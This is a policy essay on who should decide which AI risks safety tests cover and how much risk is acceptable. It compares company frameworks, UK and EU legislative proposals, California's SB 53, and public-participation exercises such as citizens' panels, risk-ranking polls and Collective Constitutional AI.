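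Some useful duties require no control over society. At the summit session, Sara Hooker, co-founder of the AI company Adaption Labs, proposed that developers report which languages their models cover and what their safety tests leave out. A government could then see that nobody had tested a model in a language that millions of its citizens speak.

Kasirzadeh wants central control over the development of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. For accumulative risks, she also proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. If a media regulator noticed that newspapers were losing readers and a labour ministry noticed that journalists were losing jobs, sharing those findings could help them see a pattern that each would otherwise miss.

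In arguing for a short list, Karnofsky said that people can adapt to slow harms, as banks do when fraud rises. But banks notice fraud because they lose money. When a town gradually loses its local reporting, no direct financial loss alerts people, so they may not adapt unless someone has the job of monitoring such harms.

Even so, monitoring comes too late to prevent the first damage, and officials may ignore the warning. AI as Normal Technology notes that at least 11 high-level panels have called for better pandemic preparation since the 2009 flu outbreak, and that governments never carried out most of their recommendations.

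### Political disputes in the form of safety tests

The objection about politics is harder to answer. If a company sets a threshold for damage to democracy, its staff must decide what damages democracy. Suppose a new model lets anyone write a persuasive letter to a legislator in seconds. Some people may welcome this because it helps those who write badly make their case, while others may fear that legislators will stop reading letters. A company that delayed the model on safety grounds would be taking a side in that disagreement, and it might not admit that it was doing so.

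Leaving such subjects out can also suit the companies. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) described mass surveillance, the use of AI in war and the environmental effects of data centres as polarising issues. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of unproven threats was more comfortable for Silicon Valley and drew attention away from existing dangers.

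The risks on the short list are also politically disputed. The same article reported that President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. A developer that removed every politically contested risk from its framework would have to remove loss of control along with disinformation.

This objection is therefore stronger against letting a company decide which social changes are harmful than against studying those changes. A developer could measure and publish how many letters its model helps people send, and let a legislature decide whether that is too many. According to Digital Watch, Rasmus Andersen, who advises heads of government for the Tony Blair Institute, argued more generally at the summit that engineers, businesses and civil society each have only a partial perspective, and that only governments, however imperfect, can bring those perspectives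 together.

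## The case for governments and parliaments deciding

A safety threshold determines how much danger people have to live with, including people who never use the product. Those who want governments and parliaments to set thresholds argue that this is a value judgement, so it should be made by people whom voters can remove. A company's board answers to its shareholders, and an expert panel answers to whoever appointed it. If either accepts too much risk on the public's behalf, the public has no regular way to replace its members.

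### Value judgements behind a number

Suppose testers agree that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of ten lives a year. They also agree that the model will speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year. One official allows the release because the model is expected to save a net 40 lives a year. Another official follows a rule that no product may have more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing over 1,000 people at once, and she refuses the release because the model's risk is ten times that limit.

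These officials accept the same figures but disagree about whether saving patients can make up for killing people who never agreed to the risk. More testing would not resolve that disagreement. Yet if the government published only the limit of 1 in 10,000, readers could easily mistake it for a safety engineering finding.

Participants at a 2025 workshop held by AISI and the OECD saw this danger in numerical limits. According to the OECD, they also warned of groupthink, because people may prioritize different risks depending on their expertise, area of influence and values.

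Besides the nuclear and aviation experts, the participants came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office, and two organisations that work on AI risk, SaferAI and Humane Intelligence. The OECD names no legislators among them. Participants wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to help set thresholds, but wide consultation doesn't settle who decides when those groups disagree.

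Company heads sometimes make such judgements openly. In October 2026 Politico asked Sam Altman how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on regulation, and he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. According to Exame's *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026), he mentioned cyberattacks, scams and other misuse, but excluded catastrophic risks such as losing control of the technology. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected him to make that choice. His trade-off may well be reasonable, and legislators make a similar one when they set a speed limit knowing that a lower limit would save lives. But drivers who dislike the limit can vote against those legislators.

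### Two parliamentary committees in the UK

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of eleven MPs from three parties, applied this reasoning to the UK in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, listing "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first. It concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

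According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to give them technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the resulting requirements. The Committee also believes that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when a company breaches them.

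Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge their own models against them. One company could therefore release a model that another would have held back, and both would have kept their promise.

The MPs' plan would give the regulator powers that AISI lacks. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Keeping the two bodies separate could also protect AISI's research, because its scientists would be able to publish their results without having to defend a decision to ban a product.

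If the government adopted this plan, AISI might measure how much readers' trust in accurate news falls after they see many AI-written stories. Ministers would have to decide whether a fall of, say, five percentage points was acceptable, or whether a limit was needed at all. The decision would be no easier for them than for a company, but MPs could question them about it in public.

British ministers already set some limits of this kind. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of written answers to Parliament, includes a January 2026 answer from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He said that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence share the work of managing these risks, including "defining thresholds for harm". His own department, which then housed AISI,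 did not set thresholds for risks that other departments were responsible for. This arrangement suits weapons because those departments have dealt with them for decades. No department is as obviously responsible for a gradual loss of trust in news, so each could reasonably assume that another was.

Parliament can also restrict a technology without a numerical threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from the Commons and the Lords, took that approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), starting from people's rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. Its evidence, from ten oral sessions and more than 70 written submissions, included accounts of sexualised deepfake images of women and girls, software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and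 minority ethnic people.

The Committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), proposes that Parliament ban some uses outright, possibly including subliminal techniques, and that other systems with a high risk of harming human rights need approval in advance. The Committee wants a public consultation on the details of any ban.

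A legislature can ban subliminal advertising by AI without estimating how many people it would harm, so bans are useful for damage that nobody knows how to measure. They work less well when the damage comes from millions of uses that are each acceptable on their own. Few MPs would ban people from asking a chatbot to summarise the news, even if newspapers lost readers as a result.

The two committees' proposals also depart from the government's usual approach. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the UK believed it should regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. Under that approach, a hospital or employer using an AI system carries most of the legal duties. The Joint Committee objected that developers can pass liability on to such users, who are often less able to spot or prevent risks.

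On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another group of MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models.

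### The negotiation of the EU's risk list

The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed the AI Act, which defines systemic risk broadly, and left others to turn that definition into a list of risks. The Commission had independent experts do this in the Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, could comment during the drafting.

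The experts' first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. Their third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a supplementary list of risks for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected in a letter to the Commission. They said that assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, and that this narrowed a law legislators had already agreed on. The final Code left discrimination outside its four mandatory risks.

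The experts could defend the change under the Act's condition about high-impact capabilities, because a much older model can also reject job applicants unfairly. But that reading settled a political question that legislators had left open. The members who objected could write to the Commission about the draft but had no vote on its wording.

### Who interprets and updates California's law

California's legislators kept more control over the wording. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change several definitions directly, including the definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law leaves every change to the elected Legislature, though an official acting alone could have updated the definitions faster.

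Much still depends on how officials carry out the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine choices such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a company's framework must be, and how officials should sort reports of AI incidents. They expect these early decisions to shape how California manages risk for years. For example, if officials accept a one-sentence explanation of how a company chose its thresholds, the public will learn little about the judgement behind them.

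Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, but gives public bodies powers to check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. This "trust but verify" approach takes its name from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A working group wrote the report after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

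Critics doubt that the state can verify much. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check them, so officials would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a first step, but they too want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

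Judges will also interpret the law. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate, but judges could not use it to add a harm the legislature left out.

Eight days after the Carnegie report, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts, under which California would trust companies even less. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel proposed having the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

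The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and they could then reconsider which harms the standards should cover.

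### OpenAI's call for democratic governance

OpenAI has also asked governments to take a larger role. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), it urged them to act quickly to establish "democratic governance for frontier AI". It proposed common transparency rules and stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release. It also called for more help for people who defend computer systems, and for measures to keep AI progress from outpacing safety work.

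The paper's detailed proposals are about cybersecurity. OpenAI wants governments to require everyone who develops, hosts or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. It cites the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

OpenAI prefers to start with safeguards people already agree on and strengthen them with experience. Governments could then act sooner on harms such as attacks on hospitals, which nearly everyone opposes. But harms people disagree about, such as damage to public debate, would probably have to wait, even though democratic decisions are most useful for those harms.

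The company had taken similar positions in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that Congress and regulators would still have to choose the capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without people must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But it also said that the international standards in the same proposal would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A government that wanted to block a model would have to pass further rules.

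Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has questioned OpenAI's support for stronger rules. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that the company opposed SB 1047, whose requirements included risk assessments and a way to shut models down. OpenAI has since supported several state measures, and the Hugging Face incident gave it good reason to change its mind. Legislators can test its sincerity by seeing whether it still supports a bill once the bill includes a threshold that would delay one of its own products.

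### Slow legislation and limited expertise

Critics of government control point to how long legislation takes. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto. More than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, a delay that LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking the government to introduce one in the next parliamentary session. Over the same period, Anthropic revised its safety policy several times.

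A partial answer is that the value judgement can change more slowly than the technology. A parliament could decide that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that limit would still make sense after the next ten models. Regulators could then work out which capabilities would put a model over the limit and revise that list every few months. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise using risk thresholds to guide capability thresholds.

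Lawfare describes the yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology as another way to keep a law up to date. But any such delegation leaves more of the important decisions to officials, often with little public attention. Delegation also helps less with damage to trust in elections, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

Governments may also know too little about AI to regulate it well. The US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A body so poorly funded may have to depend on the companies it examines. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes a programme OpenAI launched in August 2026 to give democratic oversight bodies tools and training for supervising the use of AI in national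 security. Such help could be valuable, but officials who learn the subject from a developer may also pick up its view of which risks matter.

Elected politicians do not need to run the tests themselves, however. AISI presented its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* as data for decision-makers, not as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. For example, AISI found that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours. Scientists can measure that improvement, but ministers should decide, and can do so without knowing how to write a jailbreak, whether several hours of expert work is enough protection for the public.

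Better expertise would still not give the UK authority over foreign laboratories. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Ministers could restrict what those companies sell in Britain, but could not easily stop a dangerous training run in California. British voters also have no say in who governs that state. This is one reason the Committee wants an international convention as well as a domestic law, though it insists that negotiations should not delay safeguards at home.

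### Lobbying and secret rules

Companies can also influence the politicians who are supposed to control them. A House of Lords committee warned the government in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee saw developers of open and closed models each seeking rules that would benefit them. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group Control AI, accuses AI companies of lobbying governments to stall regulation in City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

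The same small group of specialists often advises governments and works for companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has moved to OpenAI. Another of the writers, Michael Chen, now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues disclose all these moves. The moves show how hard it may be for a regulator to find experts who have not worked in the industry and will not later join it, though they are not evidence that anyone's advice was biased.

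California's panel suggested ways to make auditors less dependent on AI companies' goodwill. It recommended that the state license auditors, be able to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Jefferson Public Radio reports that companies would also pay a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service.

Supporters of government control can also argue that a company's influence on a threshold is easier to see when it has to lobby a legislature than when it sets the threshold itself. Legislatures hold hearings and publish drafts and votes, so journalists can notice when a limit disappears from a bill and ask who wanted it removed.

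That reply fails when a government makes its rules in secret. In 2026 the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Semafor reported that the White House asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but did not plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates criticised the decision, and Semafor acknowledged in its commentary that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods.

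The same commentary argued in defence that the science of testing AI is so young that there was little to hide yet. It said the framework would mainly give the government a head start in understanding new models, including their value for cyberattack and defence, which officials have good reason to keep private. On that account, the 30 days are more like an intelligence briefing than a safety inspection.

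Some secrecy is reasonable. Hassabis also wants test questions that developers cannot see in advance, and publishing a list of the weaknesses testers found could help attackers. But officials could keep that material private and still publish which harms they test for, how much risk they accept and who makes the final decision. Without that information, voters cannot judge whether the limit is too loose and may not know that one exists. They would then lose the control that justified having an elected government set the limit.

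The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants rules for Britain that would address this by requiring ministers to disclose who set a limit and on what evidence. Legislators with security clearance could also examine the secret parts, as they do for intelligence agencies in many countries. Such scrutiny is weaker than public debate, but it would involve politicians outside the executive.

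Openness does not guarantee caution. President Trump has said publicly that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", while Newsom wants the state to have the power to shut models down. Voters elected both men. Anyone who believes elected officials should set the limits has to accept that they may choose very loose ones, and that a different government may reverse the choice a few years later.

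Elections are also an imprecise way to find out what risks people will accept. Someone who likes a candidate's tax policy but wants stricter limits on AI has only one vote to express both views. Partly for this reason, some people who want public control of AI also propose citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study one question at length.

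## The case for direct participation by the public

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. The members then hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have tried assemblies and several quicker kinds of public participation on AI, but they have rarely asked participants which dangers a safety test should cover.

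### Why ask the public directly

Supporters argue that people who bear a risk have a right to a say in it, that they notice harms experts miss, and that others will more readily accept decisions ordinary people helped to make. The first argument doesn't depend on whether the public knows anything useful, but the other two are predictions that could be wrong.

In October 2026 Austin argued mainly from the public's right to a say. She criticised the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had voluntarily agreed the month before to regulate themselves. She also criticised the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Like the body Hassabis proposed, it is modelled on FINRA, but Austin points out that it has no equivalent of the federal agency that oversees FINRA. She writes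 that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private meetings, and she wants governance that is at a minimum "representative, transparent, and accountable".

A parliament could meet that description, so the right to a say does not by itself require citizens to take part directly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) says a company or regulator has the strongest moral reason to hand over a decision when it affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of involving them. One of its examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. People who never use a chatbot still cannot opt out of an epidemic that a model helped to start, or of the closure of their town's newspaper.

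Supporters of direct public participation accept that governments must regulate too, but argue that companies can act faster and know more about their own systems. Some governments are also not very democratic, and both the companies and the risks cross borders.

Upreti makes a more practical argument in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, which argues that users and civil society groups can detect harms that developers overlook, especially when bias involves a language, a cultural group or a local tradition. For example, a nurse in rural India might quickly discover that a model gives poor medical advice in her language, which a tester in California might never check. This is a good reason to ask people what goes wrong when they use AI, but a weaker reason to ask them how likely a novel pathogen is, because no one has experience of that.

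There is less evidence about acceptance, because the exercises so far have mostly measured what participants want. Ovadya and colleagues expect democratic processes to produce legitimacy and public support. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same safety rule, telling one group that citizens wrote it and the other that a company did, and comparing the reactions.

### The 2023 risk-ranking exercise

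*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise that asked members of the public which AI risks they wanted researchers to measure. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to help govern technology, recruited 1,000 Americans over two weeks in June 2023. The sample matched census figures for age, gender, income and region.

Participants used a website called AllOurIdeas to choose between pairs of endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". They could also write their own endings for others to judge. The website scored each statement by its wins and losses, so a score of 67 means, roughly, that a statement won two out of three comparisons. After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 136 statements remained, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

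These were the five highest and five lowest results:

| Score | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|
| 67 | People fully understand AI and do not rely too much on something they don't understand |
| 66 | Enough regulation to make AI a positive for society |
| 64 | Controls that check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions |
| 64 | People use AI to help others, not to hurt them |
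| 63 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works |
| 37 | People do not become too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners |
| 37 | Models do not just repeat what the user will agree with |
| 35 | Regulation of AI models like that of nuclear weapons |
| 33 | AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are |
| 20 | No regulations or disclaimers, so that AI can "run wild" |

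The statement about agreeable models may have scored low because of a typing error. The published wording lacks the word "not", and participants may have voted on that version.

Participants wrote all five top statements. If their statements had been no more popular than the organisers', this would have happened only about three times in a thousand. This is some evidence that the public notices things experts miss. But some of the top statements are so general that hardly anyone could object to them. Statements that participants added late may also have received fewer votes, which would make very high and very low scores more likely.

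The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores. The top three (oversight, understanding and governance) were about how to handle risks in general. Misuse, which included scams, hacking, weapons and disinformation, came fourth and was the highest category for a specific kind of risk. Risks from advanced AI, such as systems "taking over", came sixth. Social and economic harms, including effects on jobs, inequality and democracy, came ninth, and effects on users' wellbeing came thirteenth.

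This result is some evidence against the view that the public puts gradual social harms first. It also gives little support to a short list, because the misuse category combined bioweapons with ordinary false information. The order also depends on how the organisers sorted the statements. Cognitive impact, which covers critical thinking and literacy, ranked twelfth, although the most popular statement was about relying too much on AI.

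Six participants later met OpenAI at a roundtable. One, who used ChatGPT daily, said GPS had made people stop memorising routes and feared that AI could similarly weaken independent thinking. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies test for overreliance, monitor their models' effects after release, share data on how people use them and create ongoing forums for public input.

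OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending the roundtable, considering the results and responding to them. It did all three and also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. In its response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed relevant work it was already doing, including grants to ten teams for experiments in democratic input. But it did not commit to a particular test, threshold or date. Overreliance was not among the tracked risks in the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published two months after the report.

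### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by training a model on what the public said. Its usual method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project produced a constitution from the votes of 1,002 American adults.

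The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and normally had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and the participants contributed 1,127. After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and suggestions that training on a constitution could not achieve, the organisers had 275 left.

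The researchers wanted principles that different kinds of people would support. Software divided the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. Each statement's score was then the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed. A statement needed about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 90 per cent of each group agreed, it passed:

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

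If 99 per cent of one group agreed but only 40 per cent of the other, it failed:

0.99 × 0.40 ≈ 0.40

If the first group were twice as large as the second, nearly 80 per cent of all participants would support the failed statement, and an ordinary majority vote would have accepted it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the exercise promising but objects that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method answers only part of that objection. It protects people whose views are common in one of the two groups, but a minority of 10 per cent spread evenly across both could lose every vote.

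Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and Huang and colleagues compared them. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

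The exercise showed that a company can turn public input into a working model. But the participants were deciding how a chatbot should behave. If they wanted it to be honest, for example, Anthropic still would not know whether to test for a decline in trust in elections, or how large a decline should delay a release. Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks came from a separate process.

### Public red-teaming and citizens' panels

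Members of the public have also taken part in the testing itself through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The White House announced in May 2023 that leading developers would submit their language models to a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large computer security conference. Two months later, the Adversarial Nibbler challenge began collecting examples of harmful pictures that people could get image generators to produce. In February 2024 organisers in Greenwood, a neighbourhood of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with discussion of how AI might help or harm Black communities.

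Adversarial Nibbler mainly gave developers specific failures to fix, while in Greenwood discussion was one of the aims, and participants could consider whether and how they wanted to use the technology. Some participants in public red-teaming have had mixed feelings. One community college student liked the chance to make AI development fairer but worried that the companies were collecting valuable data from people who did not realise what they were giving away.

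Red-teaming is a good way to find harms that experts miss, since a person from a particular community may immediately recognise an insult that a developer would not. It is poorly suited to finding slow harms, because in ten minutes a participant can make a model write a false story about an election but cannot observe whether voters are losing trust. Participants also do not usually decide which result would be bad enough to stop a release.

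Citizens' panels have more time. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports on a panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states, who met in three sessions over three months. They discussed AI alongside social media, media literacy and political transparency. The panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work on "democratic resilience".

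This panel came closer to the question of societal risk than most AI exercises because it began with democracy as the thing to protect, but it was not about testing frontier models. In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California as efforts to bring public views into policy. Their organisers could convene a panel on risk thresholds if a developer or government wanted one.

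### How much power the public received

Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democracy Levels framework to measure how much decision-making power passes from an organisation to the public. They took the idea partly from the levels used for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the machine. Suppose a company must decide how much its models may reduce people's trust in accurate news. The levels would then work like this:

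| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | The company chooses when to consult the public and how to use its recommendations |
| 2 | The public writes a complete rule, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| 3 | The public's rule is binding if it is feasible, and the company has no veto |
| 4 | The company must start a binding public process whenever a stated event occurs, such as plans to release a new model |
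| 5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes, with checks on one another |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached level 1. Anthropic used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model it released, but it had not set rules in advance for accepting or rejecting what participants wrote. With such rules, the exercise could have reached level 2. They also put Meta's Community Forums, in which representative groups discuss AI, at level 1.

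By the same standard, the 2023 risk-ranking exercise was at level 1, because OpenAI promised only to listen and reply. The European panel was also at level 1, because the Commission promised the same. Public red-teaming fits better at level 0, because participants may find faults that a developer later fixes, but they do not collectively recommend or decide anything. None of these exercises gave the public control over a risk tolerance, which is consistent with what Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks.

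A high level does not guarantee that a process is representative. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its binding decisions about individual social media posts, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The researchers therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can bind itself to the result. A badly informed panel with binding powers could force a company to adopt a useless threshold. Level 1 was a sensible place to start in 2023, when nobody had much practice, but it is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement.

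### Can ordinary people do this well?

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) separates what people want from what they predict. This is its response to sceptics who doubt that people without technical training can make good decisions about frontier AI. Suppose Alice wants a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive. She may know too little medicine to choose the right advice, but she still knows what outcome she wants. An organiser should therefore ask Alice which outcome she wants and ask a doctor which advice is most likely to achieve it.

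People still need some background to judge outcomes they have never considered. When Huang and colleagues first ran their exercise, they got poor answers even after trying to explain the subject. They then excluded anyone who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. At the time, according to a survey they cite, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. The screening probably improved the answers, but it excluded people whom AI will affect as much as anyone else.

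Longer preparation is a fairer solution. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would receive three months of briefing before serving for two years. Parents of young children and people with two jobs may decline such a long commitment, which would leave the council with too many people who have free time. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying members and replacing those who decline with similar people. They cannot easily correct for interest in the subject, because the people most worried about AI are also the most likely to accept.

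The two exercises with about 1,000 participants both had this problem, to different degrees. The organisers balanced both samples by age, gender, income and geography, but Huang and colleagues could not balance theirs by race because the recruitment company did not track it. In the 2023 risk ranking, the six people at the roundtable came from the first few who offered to attend. Their comments about overreliance are useful as examples, but are weak evidence of how common the worry is.

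### Who frames the question

Organisers influence the results before anyone votes. In the risk-ranking exercise, they wrote two thirds of the statements. They also removed entries they could not act on, including one arguing that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing these entries was reasonable because the exercise was meant to produce tests, and there is no test for whether AI should exist. But it also means the results cannot show how many participants would have preferred no AI.

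Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* warns that software used to summarize thousands of comments also has influence, because it determines which views remain visible. The piece recommends preserving disagreement, letting readers trace a summary back to the original comments and letting the people described challenge the summary. Even the experiment on Alice's kind of problem used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn participants' statements into draft objectives. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such uses of AI but concludes that they have worked only in carefully designed settings and are not yet dependable everywhere.

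An independent organiser, published data and the freedom to add new statements would all help. Huang and colleagues released participants' anonymised contributions so others could repeat the selection. Critics could then show, for example, that a slightly lower cut-off would have admitted a principle the company disliked. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues more broadly that people must be able to contest how companies define the public interest.

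### Secret information and foreign publics

A public panel on biological weapons can set a tolerance for risk with little of the information that nobody should publish. Members do not need to learn how to make a pathogen to discuss whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is acceptable. Testers can then examine the model in private.

A public panel that set a limit on risk would still have to trust the testers' estimates. If testers reported a risk of 1 in 20,000 when the evidence pointed to 1 in 2,000, the panel's limit would offer little protection. An auditor with security clearance could check the estimate, which is a reason to combine public participation with independent inspection.

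A model trained in California may affect people in Kenya or Indonesia, but a thousand Americans cannot consent to that risk on their behalf. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may currently be better placed than governments to hold a worldwide deliberation. It acknowledges that the result would have limited legitimacy if the participants were unrepresentative, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected this.

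That comparison is not very reassuring, because the correction took generations in many countries and the excluded people suffered the consequences. The European panel is a more useful precedent. It brought together people from 27 countries, and the Commission had the authority to act on their advice in all of them. No body has that authority worldwide, so a global panel could reveal disagreements between countries but not settle them.

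### Consultation that changes nothing

The complaint best supported by the record so far is that companies consult the public and then do what they had already planned. *Why Most Efforts Towards Democratic AI Fall Short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the usual processes superficial at best and warns that they can create an appearance of equality without meaningful change. *Let the Public Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, was written by people who organise public deliberations at Stanford University, yet it argues that voluntary experiments are not enough.

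Official standards can also fail to require that public participation influence decisions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, includes a rating scale for public participation. The highest rating requires participation, responses to comments, communication about risks and efforts to educate the public. An organisation could earn that rating while rejecting every suggestion it received.

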